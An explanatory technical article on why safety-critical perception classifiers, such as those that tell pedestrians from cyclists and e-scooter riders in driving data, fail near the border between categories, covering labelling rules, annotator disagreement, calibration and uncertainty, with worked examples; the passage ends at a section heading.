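# Failures of safety-critical perception classifiers near the border between two categories

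## What a perception classifier does where two categories meet

A perception classifier is a software component that assigns sensor data to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier for road scenes might use the categories pedestrian, cyclist and car. One for driver monitoring might use eyes on the road and eyes off the road, and one for microscope images might use malaria parasite and white blood cell. The classifier is usually part of a larger perception function, which turns sensor data into a description of the world that the system acts on. Engineers call that function safety-critical when a wrong description can injure or kill someone.

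Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn categories from examples that already have a label, the answer assigned by a person or a labelling rule. These classifiers do well on ordinary inputs, but their errors cluster where two categories meet, such as a person standing astride a bicycle waiting for a green light. Even a classifier with an excellent average score can do little better than random guessing on such inputs.

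### From sensor to action

Pedestrians and cyclists are a convenient first example because they look alike but behave differently. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024), a paper on searching driving data, cites their different intent and behaviour as the reason to distinguish them. A pedestrian can stop or turn within a step, much faster than a cyclist at speed.

Suppose a car approaches a junction with somebody near the kerb. Its camera sends an image to a detector, the software that finds objects. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes the detector's stages. The detector first proposes rectangles, or boxes, that may contain something. Its classifier then gives each box a score for every category, including "background", which means nothing of interest. The detector discards boxes in which no object category reaches a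 threshold score (0.3 in the paper's experiments). It then removes duplicates and sends the remaining boxes, with their categories, to the planning software. The planner predicts where each road user will go, and the car brakes, gives way or drives on.

In an invented example, a classifier scores the person at the kerb 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.45 for cyclist and 0.07 for background, and outputs "pedestrian". In the next frame a front wheel comes into view, the pedestrian and cyclist scores move to 0.44 and 0.50, and the output becomes "cyclist". The street and the scores have changed very little, but a planner that receives only the category has no information about how close the scores were, and it may now predict a different path. Repeated changes like this in one tracked object are called label flicker. Label flicker preceded the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car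 killed a woman pushing a bicycle.

The distance at which a classifier's score crosses the detection threshold also matters. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop at a stop sign. At 48 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 on wet. If the score first crosses the threshold when the sign is 30 metres away, the car can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one.

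*Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a tracker that classifies road users by the size of their footprint in laser-scanner data. In a small street trial, it classified 47 of 48 tracks correctly. The one error confused a cyclist with a pedestrian. The cyclist was riding straight at the sensor, which hid nearly all of the bicycle's length, and length is the only measurement that separates the two categories because their widths are similar. A track counted as correct if the right category held for most of its duration, so the score doesn't reflect brief changes of category within a track, which the researchers observed while the size estimate was still growing.

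### Boundary, region and slice

The place where the output changes is the decision boundary. For a classifier whose output on input $x$ is $\hat{y}(x)$, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define the boundary between categories $i$ and $j$ as

$$\mathcal{B}_{i,j} = \{\, x : \forall \varepsilon > 0,\ \exists x' \text{ with } \lVert x - x' \rVert < \varepsilon \text{ and } \{\hat{y}(x), \hat{y}(x')\} = \{i, j\} \,\}.$$

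An input lies on the boundary if an arbitrarily small change to it can switch the output between the two categories. The neighbourhood of the boundary contains every input within a chosen distance $\tau$ of the boundary.

A border region is a looser, more practical category: the inputs near the meeting of two categories for which the classifier's output is unstable, often wrong, or disputed among people. It can differ from the mathematical neighbourhood, since people can disagree about an image that a model places firmly on one side. A border case is a single input from the region. A border pair is two nearly identical inputs that the classifier puts in different categories.

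Labeling rules can put the border between two categories in an odd place. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) report in *Ambiguous Annotations* that a widely adopted rule for street images counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian, even on a saddle. A woman sitting on her bicycle at a traffic light with one foot on the road is therefore a pedestrian until she lifts that foot. Even a classifier that follows the rule perfectly will label her differently in two nearly identical video frames, taken a fraction of a second apart. If a parked car hides the foot, nobody can apply the rule.

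To find out how a classifier performs on such inputs, testers need a slice, a defined subset of the test data with its own result. Schwirten and colleagues list four slices for the EuroCity Persons dataset, a public benchmark for pedestrian detection. "Reasonable" contains people more than 40 pixels tall and less than 40% hidden, "small" contains those between 30 and 60 pixels tall, "occluded" contains those 40 to 80% hidden, and "all" contains nearly everyone taller than 20 pixels. These slices divide people by size and visibility, and none isolates people who might be riders.

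Finding examples nearer the border takes some searching. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* describes a search of a driving dataset of 360 scenes for video segments in which a pedestrian's bounding box overlaps a cyclist's. The search returned 62 matches from a single camera channel. Boxes also overlap when a pedestrian passes in front of a cyclist, so someone still has to check which matches are border cases.

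Measuring overall accuracy is no substitute for examining the boundary between categories. Lee and colleagues point out that two models with similar accuracy can have boundaries of quite different shape, and a simple calculation shows how much an average can leave out.

### Two bell curves

Suppose a classifier chooses between categories A and B using a single number $x$ that summarizes the evidence. In the laser-scanner case, $x$ might be the length of the footprint, rescaled so that zero lies midway between a typical pedestrian and a typical cyclist. In each category, $x$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is −2 for A and +2 for B. The classifier outputs A when $x$ is below 0 and B when it is above. The two categories are equally common; if one were rarer, the best threshold would shift.

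The classifier mislabels an input of category A when the input's $x$ is above 0, which is two standard deviations above A's mean. This happens with probability $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $z$. By symmetry, B has the same error rate, so the overall error rate is also 2.3%.

The strip from −0.5 to +0.5 contains $\Phi(2.5) - \Phi(1.5)$, or 6.1%, of the inputs. Errors inside the strip make up $\Phi(2.5) - \Phi(2)$, or about 1.65%, of all inputs, so the error rate there is 27%. The strip contains 73% of all the classifier's errors, and the error rate outside it is only 0.7%.

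Suppose the developers measure an overall error rate of 2.3% in testing and release the classifier, and customers then use it in a district full of delivery riders who mount, dismount and push their bicycles all day. The strip's share of inputs rises from 6.1% to 30%. If the error rates stay at 27% inside the strip and 0.7% outside it, the overall error rate becomes 0.30 × 27% + 0.70 × 0.7%, or about 8.6%. This is nearly four times the tested figure, although the classifier has not changed. The counts for 10,000 inputs are as follows.

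| | Inside the strip | Outside the strip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: inputs | 606 | 9,394 | 10,000 |
| Test: errors | 165 | 62 | 227 |
| Deployment: inputs | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Deployment: errors | 819 | 46 | 865 |

When the two categories are equally common, a threshold of zero already gives the fewest errors, so changing it would not help in the strip. The 27% comes from the overlap of the curves, and only evidence that separates them, such as data from a second sensor or a view from another angle, can reduce it. A real deployment would probably also change the two error rates that the example holds fixed, so the 8.7% is an illustration of the mechanism rather than a forecast.

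A classifier is calibrated when the probabilities it outputs match how often it is right. For the same curves, the true probability that an input belongs to B is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$, which is 50% at the boundary, 88% at $x = 0.5$ and above 99.9% at $x = 2$. A classifier that outputs these probabilities is calibrated, so of the inputs it gives an 88% probability of belonging to B, 88% do belong to B.

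A second classifier could output $1/(1+e^{-8x})$ instead. It would put every input in the same category and have the same 2.3% error, but its confidence at $x = 0.5$ would be 98%. A planner that slows the car only when confidence drops below 95% would slow with the calibrated classifier but not with this one. Far from the border the two outputs are almost identical, so the overconfidence is worst near the border, where it does the most harm and is least likely to show up in an average over ordinary inputs.

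### Telling a border failure from its neighbours

In a border failure, the input plausibly fits two of the categories the classifier was trained on, and a small natural change, such as the next video frame or a slight turn of the body, switches the output from one to the other. Four other problems can produce the same wrong category or a similarly low score, but they need different repairs.

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that somebody has deliberately altered, so slightly that a person would still give the original answer while the classifier gives another. The alteration is the cause of the error if the classifier is right on the original by a comfortable margin and people put both versions in the same category. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, build the distinction between adversarial and borderline inputs into an automatic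 search. They draw a sphere of fixed radius around each correctly classified input and look for points on its surface where the category changes, which they normally count as faults. Where the spheres of two differently labelled inputs overlap, they treat the shared area as uncertain and report no fault, reasoning that a boundary has to lie somewhere. This answers an old complaint against robustness testing, that no classifier with more than one category could pass it everywhere. But a team that relies on such a tool alone will learn nothing about how its classifier behaves in border regions, because the tool discards them by design.

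No trained category fits an unfamiliar input, but the classifier still has to pick one from its list. A tester can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from border cases by showing each input to several people, along with the same list and the added option "none of these". The input is a border case if people split between two listed categories, and unfamiliar if they agree on "none of these".

Software monitors respond very differently to ambiguous inputs and to inputs that belong to no category. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) compared 16 such monitors, called supervisors, which flag inputs a classifier is likely to get wrong. They scored each supervisor by the probability that it raises a stronger alarm for a problematic input than for an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. For a classifier of handwritten digits, a supervisor that measures how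 evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities scored 0.97 on digits made to be ambiguous and 0.79 on pictures of clothing. A supervisor that measures how far the network's internal activity lies from anything in training scored 0.98 on the clothing but 0.31, which is worse than chance, on the ambiguous digits.

The images were small and grey, and the researchers deliberately added ambiguous examples to the training data, which makes the contrast in the results stronger. Even so, a developer who installs a monitor for strange objects has little reason to expect it to catch border cases.

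The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated driving, gives geography, time of day and the presence of certain road features as examples. The domain's limits apply to conditions such as fog density and are unrelated to the decision boundary between two categories, though people use the word "boundary" for both. Keeping the object the same and changing the condition shows whether the condition caused an error. If a classifier mislabels a person on a bicycle in fog but labels the same person and bicycle correctly at noon in clear air, the fog caused the error.

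Vassilev and colleagues tested current detection models in simulated scenes with varied weather and light, and checked them qualitatively on recordings from a real car. They found that fog and low sun weakened the models most. A system can also be unsure whether it has left its domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which sets rules for automated valet parking, covers the case where a car only appears to have left, for example because its position estimate is briefly off. The trip may continue once the system confirms that the car is inside.

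The remaining problem is the missed detection, in which the classifier receives no object to classify. Error-sorting tools such as the one in *TIDE* (2020) check the detector's final output for missed detections. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026) applies this kind of sorting to blood-smear images. It compares each output box with the true box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the result is at least 0.50 and the category is wrong, the error counts as a classification error. If no output matches a real object, the object counts as missed.

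The output alone doesn't show whether a missed object had no proposed box or had one that the classifier scored as background. Looking inside the detector for a proposed box on the object is a better test. Miller and colleagues did this for two well-known detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Faster R-CNN failed to detect about 29% of the objects and RetinaNet about 33%. Only 20% of Faster R-CNN's failures and 6% of RetinaNet's had no proposed box. In 58% and 78% of failures, respectively, there was a good box but the classifier scored it as background, and in 12% and 10% it scored it as another object category. So most of the failures were classification errors, many of them plausibly at the border between "object" and "nothing there". Both detectors are older designs and newer ones may divide their failures differently, but it is worth checking for a proposed box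 in any detector that proposes them.

### One rider, several problems

A person on an electric scooter comes out from behind a parked van on a foggy evening. The car's classifier has categories for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) point out in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* that the rider looks very much like a pedestrian but can travel at up to 45 km/h (12.5 metres per second).

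A scooter rider who comes out from behind a van in fog can fit several kinds of failure at once. People given the category list may split between "pedestrian", because the rider is upright, and "cyclist", because of the wheels, and some will answer "none of these". The input is then both a border case and an unfamiliar one. If removing the fog in a simulator improves the output, that points to the limit of the operational design domain as well. The detector's output also depends on the moment. It may produce no box while the van hides most of the rider, then half a second later produce a box around a head and torso, which aren't enough to distinguish a rider from a walker. The only kind of failure missing is deliberate alteration, which a sticker on the scooter could add.

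Results from real detectors are consistent with this. In *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) built what was, to their knowledge, the first vision model for the task. A general detector finds people, and a second network classifies them as scooter riders or pedestrians. The second network was right more than 91% of the time, but the full system found only about 75% of the riders. Gilroy and colleagues tested this design on 1,130 images in which obstacles hide anything from none to nearly all of the person, and its accuracy was 0.439. Their own version, which extends the box around a detected person further downward when its shape suggests the person is partly hidden, reached 0.599. Its accuracy still generally fell as more of the rider was hidden. Many of the obstacles were added digitally, so the exact figures may not hold on real streets.

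It is more practical for an engineer to record every test that comes back positive than to look for a single cause, because the repairs affect one another. Adding a category for scooter riders, as Apurv and colleagues did, makes the rider familiar to the classifier, but it also creates a new border between scooter riders and pedestrians.

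## Borders in the world, in the labels and in the model

When developers give scooter riders their own category, they change the labels and, after retraining, the classifier, but not the riders themselves. "The border between pedestrian and cyclist" can therefore mean a border in the world, in the labels or in the model, and fixing one may leave the others unchanged.

The border in the world lies where one category gradually becomes another, as with the stages of a disease, or where things from two categories combine, as with a person and a bicycle. The border in the labels lies where a labelling rule, or the annotator applying it, switches from one category to the other. The border in the model is the trained classifier's decision boundary. It isn't written down, and testers can find it only by feeding inputs to the classifier and observing the output.

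A person pushing a bicycle is on the border between pedestrian and cyclist in the world itself. She moves at walking speed, but she takes up the length of a bicycle and could be riding it within seconds. A one-sentence labelling rule can settle her category, but whether the classifier's output matches the rule depends on its training images. If nearly all the bicycles in those images had riders, the classifier may label her a cyclist because there are wheels next to her body, even if the rule makes her a pedestrian.

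Anyone who sees an e-scooter rider clearly knows what he is, but if the list of categories has no entry for e-scooter riders, somebody has to decide which category to put them in. Wheelchair users present the same problem, and they also raise the question of whether "pedestrian" means a person on foot or anyone who uses the pavement and the crossings.

Diseases often progress gradually but are labelled in discrete grades. On the usual clinical scale, for example, diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) is graded mild if the only damage is microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and moderate if there is somewhat more than that. One small haemorrhage can therefore move an eye from mild to moderate, although the disease has barely advanced. In a photograph, microaneurysms and small haemorrhages may both be red dots a few pixels wide, so the model's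 border between the two grades may depend on details that are not in the scale.

### The same person under different rules

Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes a large driving dataset. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper that introduced it, lists four types of labelled object: vehicles, pedestrians, signs and cyclists. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces Waymo's instructions to annotators, which classify people on "kick scooters (including electric kick scooters), segways, skateboards, etc." as pedestrians and include the scooter in the label. Someone riding a bicycle is a cyclist, but someone pushing one is a pedestrian, and the label leaves out the bicycle.

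Other annotators follow different rules. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) describes a dataset of 8,706 street images from Gothenburg with a separate category for e-scooter riders. *Mixed Signals*, a laser-scanner dataset recorded by several vehicles and a roadside unit, has a category for small personal vehicles such as electric scooters. Scale AI, a company that labels data for others, includes a "pedestrian with object" category in its *Private Docs Introduction*.

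| Rules | Person pushing a bicycle | E-scooter rider | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Dataset | Pedestrian, without the bicycle | Pedestrian, with the scooter | Not mentioned |
| Rasch and Pai | Pedestrian and bicycle, two labels | E-scooterist, one label | Not mentioned |
| *Mixed Signals* | Not mentioned | Personal mobility vehicle, with the rider | Not mentioned |
| Scale AI | Pedestrian with object | Pedestrian with object | Pedestrian with object |

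Schwirten and colleagues report a rule for labelling street images under which a woman waiting on her bicycle at a red light, with one foot on the road, is a pedestrian. Rasch and Pai would label her a cyclist, because they count a rider as a cyclist even when she is stationary or still mounting. A classifier that learned one rule perfectly would lose marks on a test set labelled under the other, and those lost marks would not measure how well it perceives the scene. Kitware's *MEVA Annotation Definitions*, written for a collection of activity videos, use an even broader category, with skateboards and foot-powered scooters labelled "bicycle".

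Even a single set of labeling rules can contradict itself. The definitions published with *Mixed Signals* count electric bikes as bicycles and group mopeds with motorcycles, but the instructions given to annotators group electric bikes with motorcycles and mopeds with small personal vehicles. For unclear objects, the same instructions give "do not label" in one place and "use 'unsure' category" in another, although the list of categories has no "unsure". Scale AI has a further category, "wheeled pedestrian", for people on skateboards and unpowered scooters, who are already included under "pedestrian with object".

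Annotators also break clear rules. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* reports that Waymo's labels often violate Waymo's own guidelines. Its researchers needed a test set that strictly followed the guidelines, so they selected 101 images by hand. The border in the labels is therefore where annotators actually drew it, and a developer who has read only the guidelines may be wrong about what the classifier learned.

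The classifier can influence the labels in turn. Rasch and Pai had a model draw and name the boxes, then had three people correct them. Rasch and Pai then trained a model on the corrected labels, compared its output with those labels, and reviewed the differences until they found no more problems. This process saves a lot of work and catches slips, but it misses border cases where the model and the annotator made the same arbitrary choice, because only differences are reviewed.

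Waymo's public dataset puts scooter riders and people on foot in one category. That is a defensible rule for a dataset, but a planner that predicts movement from the category needs a finer one. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo's own cars have to distinguish scooter and skateboard riders from people on foot.

An attribute, a note attached to a label, can preserve the distinction without a new category. *Radar-Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a review of driving datasets, reports that annotators of the View-of-Delft dataset recorded whether an object was moving, parked, sitting or "pushed". A tester can search for "pushed" to find some border cases.

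### Scooter riders in nuScenes

nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, does have separate categories for wheelchair users and for "personal mobility", meaning people on scooters and similar devices. Both are rare. *NuScenes Dataset*, a summary sheet that cites the dataset's makers, lists 395 personal-mobility boxes out of 1,166,187, which is 0.03%, and 503 wheelchair boxes.

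There are fewer riders than boxes. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, and *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that annotators labelled two frames per second. One rider can therefore account for about 40 boxes, so the 395 boxes might come from as few as ten people.

The detection benchmark does not use these boxes. A table in the supplement to *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset, maps the 23 original categories to the 10 that count in the detection challenge. Personal mobility, wheelchair and stroller all map to "void". The makers explain that they merged similar categories and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations.

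Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though. Police officers have only 727 boxes and construction workers 9,161, and both became pedestrians, while objects that people push or pull have 24,605 boxes and became void. Somebody evidently judged police officers, but not people in wheelchairs, similar enough to pedestrians to keep.

Leaving scooter riders out of the ranking is reasonable on statistical grounds. If there were ten of them and a detector found eight, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 49% to 94%, which is far too wide for comparing detectors.

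But after the removal, the benchmark doesn't measure whether a detector finds scooter riders, or whether it calls them pedestrians or bicycles when it does. A detector loses no points for missing every wheelchair user, and might even score worse for drawing a pedestrian box around one, if the scoring software has no true box to match and counts a false alarm. The published score for pedestrians covers only the people whom the makers readily labeled as pedestrians, and these are the easier cases.

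A developer doesn't have to accept this, since the original boxes are still in the dataset. There are 898 boxes for scooter and wheelchair users together, so the developer could list what its detector did at each one. The list would be too short for a reliable percentage, but it would show whether the detector regularly missed wheelchair users.

Moments of change are harder to recover from the labels. Fong and colleagues explain that each object in nuScenes keeps one category for its whole track, while its attributes can change. When a cyclist gets off, annotators can change the bicycle's attribute from "with rider" to "without rider". The benchmark's overall score includes attribute errors, but such moments will hardly affect the average over all objects, so a tester interested in them has to extract them separately.

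### How often people disagree

In an early large study of disagreement, *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human judgements for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten everyday categories such as cat, dog and truck. They published the full spread of answers as CIFAR-10H. Networks they trained on this spread did better on images from other collections than networks trained on a single answer per image.

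Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, measured disagreement on something close to the cases above. Five annotators looked at the same people in six driving datasets and chose a means of transport for each one: on foot, bicycle, personal mobility device, wheelchair or unknown. To allow for agreement by luck, the researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa,

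$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Here $P$ was 94.96% and $P_e$ was 68.78%, because most people in the images were on foot, so kappa came to 0.84.

The detailed counts are more informative than the kappa. Of 5,842 people, the annotators were unanimous on 5,336 and split on 506 (8.7%). Most of the splits involved an "unknown" label, meaning that at least one annotator declined to decide. Excluding everyone with an "unknown" label leaves 5,343 people, with 130 splits between named categories (2.4%). In 114 of those splits, a single annotator disagreed with the other four, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues usually attribute to error. In one image, the dissenting annotator seems to have swapped two neighbouring people.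 The annotators were more evenly divided on the remaining 16 people (0.3%).

That small number measures how rare border cases are in ordinary driving data, not how much people disagree when they see one. The annotators had trained together until their answers converged, the researchers left out people who appeared small in the image, and scooter and wheelchair users made up less than 1% of each dataset. The share of border cases also varies by place. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* reports that Waymo's cars met scooter and skateboard riders 8 to 9 times as often in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, and met riders who were both close and fast 17 times as often.

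Rasch and Pai ran a smaller test in which three annotators independently labelled 258 images. The average pairwise kappa was 0.82 overall, 0.78 for small objects and 0.96 for large ones, so some of the disagreement comes from distance and a closer view would remove it. Agreement was high for e-scooter riders (0.94) and cyclists (0.92) and lower for parked e-scooters (0.73). People don't seem to find a category for scooter riders hard to apply, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to add one. However, the researchers matched boxes only within a category, so a person whom one annotator called a cyclist and another a pedestrian probably counts the same as a person whom one of them overlooked.

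Medical readers have the advantage of being able to discuss a case. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, compared the majority vote of retinal specialists on diabetic eye photographs with the grade that the specialists reached after discussion. The most common reason for a difference was that the majority had missed microaneurysms that were visible in the photograph, even though the eye was not between two grades.

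### Uncertainty that more data can remove

Disagreement can come from careless reading, a distant object, a vague rule or an object that really is between the two categories. Engineers usually group these causes into two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty comes from gaps in what the classifier has learned, and more training examples of the right kind will shrink it. Irreducible uncertainty remains no matter how many examples the developers add, because the input lacks the information needed to decide.

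Uncertainty is only irreducible for a given input and a given set of categories. If a parked car hides the cyclist's foot, more images with hidden feet won't reveal it, but a second camera might. If annotators disagree about a wheelchair user because the rule doesn't cover the case, adding a sentence to the rule will settle it. The uncertainty about the eye is harder to remove because the disease advances gradually. A sharper rule would only move the point at which two nearly identical eyes get different grades.

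A common way to tell the two kinds apart is to train several networks on the same task with different random starting points and compare their outputs. If $p_\theta$ is the output of network $\theta$ for an input and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, then

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big] + I.$$

The left side is the uncertainty of the averaged output. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, an estimate of the irreducible part. The remainder $I$ is the disagreement between networks, which more data should reduce.

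Suppose four networks classify an image of a person astride a bicycle, and each gives 50% to pedestrian and 50% to cyclist. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it from the individual networks' own uncertainty. Now suppose two networks give 99% to pedestrian and two give 99% to cyclist. The average is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit, but each network alone has an uncertainty of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the networks. More images of people astride bicycles would probably help in the second situation and do little in the first. This method can miss errors, because networks trained on the same data can all be confidently wrong about the same image.

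They can also share a false confidence that the labels taught them. Suppose ten annotators look at an image, six answer "pedestrian" and four answer "cyclist". If the developers keep the whole distribution, the usual training penalty for a classifier that gives probability $p$ to "pedestrian" is

$$L(p) = -0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.6$. If they take a majority vote first, the penalty is $-\ln p$, which keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1. The vote turns a divided opinion into a lesson in certainty.

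The choice between the majority label and the full distribution also affects testing. Measured against the majority label, a classifier that outputs 0.99 has a penalty of 0.01 and one that outputs 0.6 has a penalty of 0.51, so the overconfident classifier scores much better. Measured against the full distribution, their penalties are 1.85 and 0.67, so the classifier that outputs 0.6 scores better.

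Keeping the distribution of votes costs money because several people have to label each image. For most images a second opinion adds little, so it makes sense to assign the extra annotators to suspected border cases. The vote shares describe what people guess, including the careless ones, so six votes in ten for a hidden foot being on the ground don't give a 60% chance that it is.

### People and classifier compared

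A developer who has several human answers and the classifier's probabilities for each image can sort the images into four groups that need different work.

| | Classifier confident | Classifier unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | Compare the answers. If they differ, look for a labelling error or a misleading pattern in the training data. | Add training examples of this kind, or a closer view. |
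| **People disagree** | Check the rule, then train and test on the distribution of answers. | Seek better evidence or a better set of categories, and plan an action that is safe either way. |

Ordinary data collection helps most with cases where people agree on the label but the classifier has low confidence. A wheelchair user in clear view is probably one of these cases, because the datasets contain so few wheelchair users. When people disagree too, the classifier's low confidence is appropriate. A team that responds by ordering thousands more single labels will spend a lot of money to make the classifier confident without good reason.

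A classifier's confidence is harder to judge when people disagree about the image. The classifier may have learned a precise rule that those people didn't know, such as the one about a foot on the ground. An inexpensive check is to give the rule to new annotators. If they agree with each other and with the classifier, the classifier was right under that rule. If they still disagree with each other, its confidence has no identifiable basis.

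The most dangerous inputs are those where people agree on the answer and the classifier confidently gives a different one. No monitor that looks for low confidence will catch them. They also look like successes in any test that records only confidence, so human answers are needed to identify them.

All of this requires border cases, and ordinary datasets contain few. Testers can generate images meant to be ambiguous, but they still need people to label them to confirm that people disagree about the category.

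### Can a border case be misclassified?

If nobody can say whether the person astride the bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, neither output counts as a failure when calculating an error rate. An error rate needs a right answer for every input, and a team that invents one for a disputed image is measuring its own choice. Leaving such images out is also reasonable when ranking two models, since arbitrary labels only add noise.

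However, the car still has to act, and it can hit a person whose category is in dispute even when the label is correct. Waymo's public rules, for example, class e-scooter riders as pedestrians. The *nuScenes* supplement reports that moving pedestrians in its dataset average 1.3 metres per second, while *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* defines a fast scooter rider as one who exceeds 5 metres per second. If a planner receives the label "pedestrian" and assumes an average walking pace, it will predict that the rider covers 2.6 metres in two seconds, when a fast rider would cover more than 10. A planner that also uses measured speed would do better, but not while the rider is still waiting at the kerb.

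Classifying a person riding along a crosswalk as a cyclist doesn't necessarily make the car's response safer. Waymo's engineers found that their core test scenarios poorly covered riders who start along a crosswalk and then suddenly leave it. A planner that predicts such a rider will stay in his lane could be as badly wrong as one that predicts he will walk. Either label can therefore lead to an unsafe action, and choosing the correct one doesn't ensure that the car leaves him enough room.

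This reply works only if "unsafe" has a standard of its own, which physical quantities can provide. A tester can require the car to stay at least a given distance from the person, at no more than a given speed, whatever the classifier's output. The tester can then pass or fail the car without deciding which category the person belongs to. This test also doesn't penalize harmless errors, such as mistaking a police officer for a construction worker, because the car should give both the same room.

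## Why classifiers are weaker near a decision boundary

Classifiers make more mistakes near a border than away from it, even where people agree on the right answer. Part of the reason is that the inputs may not contain enough information to decide. The rest is how developers train classifiers and measure success.

### Inputs that fit both categories

For an input $x$, let $\eta(x)$ (the Greek letter eta) be the probability that the true category is B, given everything the classifier receives. If B stands for cyclist, and 30% of road users with a certain footprint in laser-scanner data are cyclists, then $\eta$ is 0.3 for that footprint. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use this function to define the best possible rule, which is to output B when $\eta$ is above 1/2 and A otherwise. The rule is wrong whenever the less likely category turns out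 to be the true one, so its error rate is

$$R^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all inputs. No classifier that works from the same inputs can have a lower error rate. Where $\eta$ is exactly 0.5, every classifier is wrong half the time, however good it is elsewhere.

For the two bell curves with means of −2 and +2, this floor is the 2.3% that a threshold of 0 already achieves. If a second sensor has the same two bell curves and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the best rule is to add the two sensors' numbers, which lowers the error rate to 0.23%. For inputs that measure exactly 0 on the first sensor, the error rate falls from 50% to 2.3%, because the classification depends only on the second sensor's number. Real sensors share some causes of error, such as distance, so the gain on a real car would be smaller.

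### A misplaced boundary costs little accuracy

Real classifiers usually do worse than the floor, because they depart from the best rule for some inputs. Audibert and Tsybakov give the extra error of a classifier $f$, compared with the best rule $f^*$, as

$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|2\eta(x)-1| \cdot \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq f^*(x)\}\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for inputs where the two rules differ and 0 for the rest. The factor $|2\eta-1|$ is how much each difference increases the probability of error. It is 0.98 for an input with $\eta = 0.99$, 0.1 for an input with $\eta = 0.55$, and zero at $\eta = 0.5$. Departing from the best rule on a nearly certain input therefore adds about ten times as much error as departing from it on an input close to the border. As a result, training for overall accuracy does very little to determine the exact position of the boundary.

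In the bell-curve example, the best threshold makes 227 errors in 10,000 inputs. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.1 adds about 5 errors, and moving it to 0.25 adds about 34. The number of added errors grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, because a small shift affects few inputs, and those inputs are almost as likely to belong to one category as the other. At 0.25, accuracy drops only from 97.7% to 97.4%, but the classifier misses 4.0% of category B instead of 2.3%. Chance alone can change the error count on a test set of 10,000 by about 29 in either direction, so a tester who looks only at accuracy could easily overlook the shift.

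How much this matters depends on how many inputs are close to undecidable. Statisticians describe that with the Mammen–Tsybakov margin condition, which requires constants $C_0 > 0$ and $\alpha \ge 0$ such that

$$P\big(0 < |\eta(x) - \tfrac12| \le t\big) \le C_0\, t^{\alpha} \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

The left side is the share of inputs whose probability lies within $t$ of one half. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how fast that share shrinks as $t$ decreases. When $\alpha = 0$, the condition places no restriction on the share. A large $\alpha$ means that few inputs have probabilities near one half, and in the extreme case there is a gap around one half with no inputs in it. For the two bell curves, $\eta$ lies between 45% and 55% for about 0.54% of inputs and between 40% and 60% for about 1.1%. Doubling the width doubles the share, so $\alpha$ is 1.

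Audibert and Tsybakov prove that if a classifier's estimate of $\eta$ is typically off by some amount $\varepsilon$, its extra error is at most of the order of $\varepsilon^{1+\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the error in the estimated probabilities cuts this bound to a quarter. This helps classifiers reach high accuracy from limited data, but it is a safety concern because a classifier can be nearly as accurate as possible overall with rather poor estimates near the border. The condition depends on the mix of inputs, which can change from one district to the next.

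### When one category is rare

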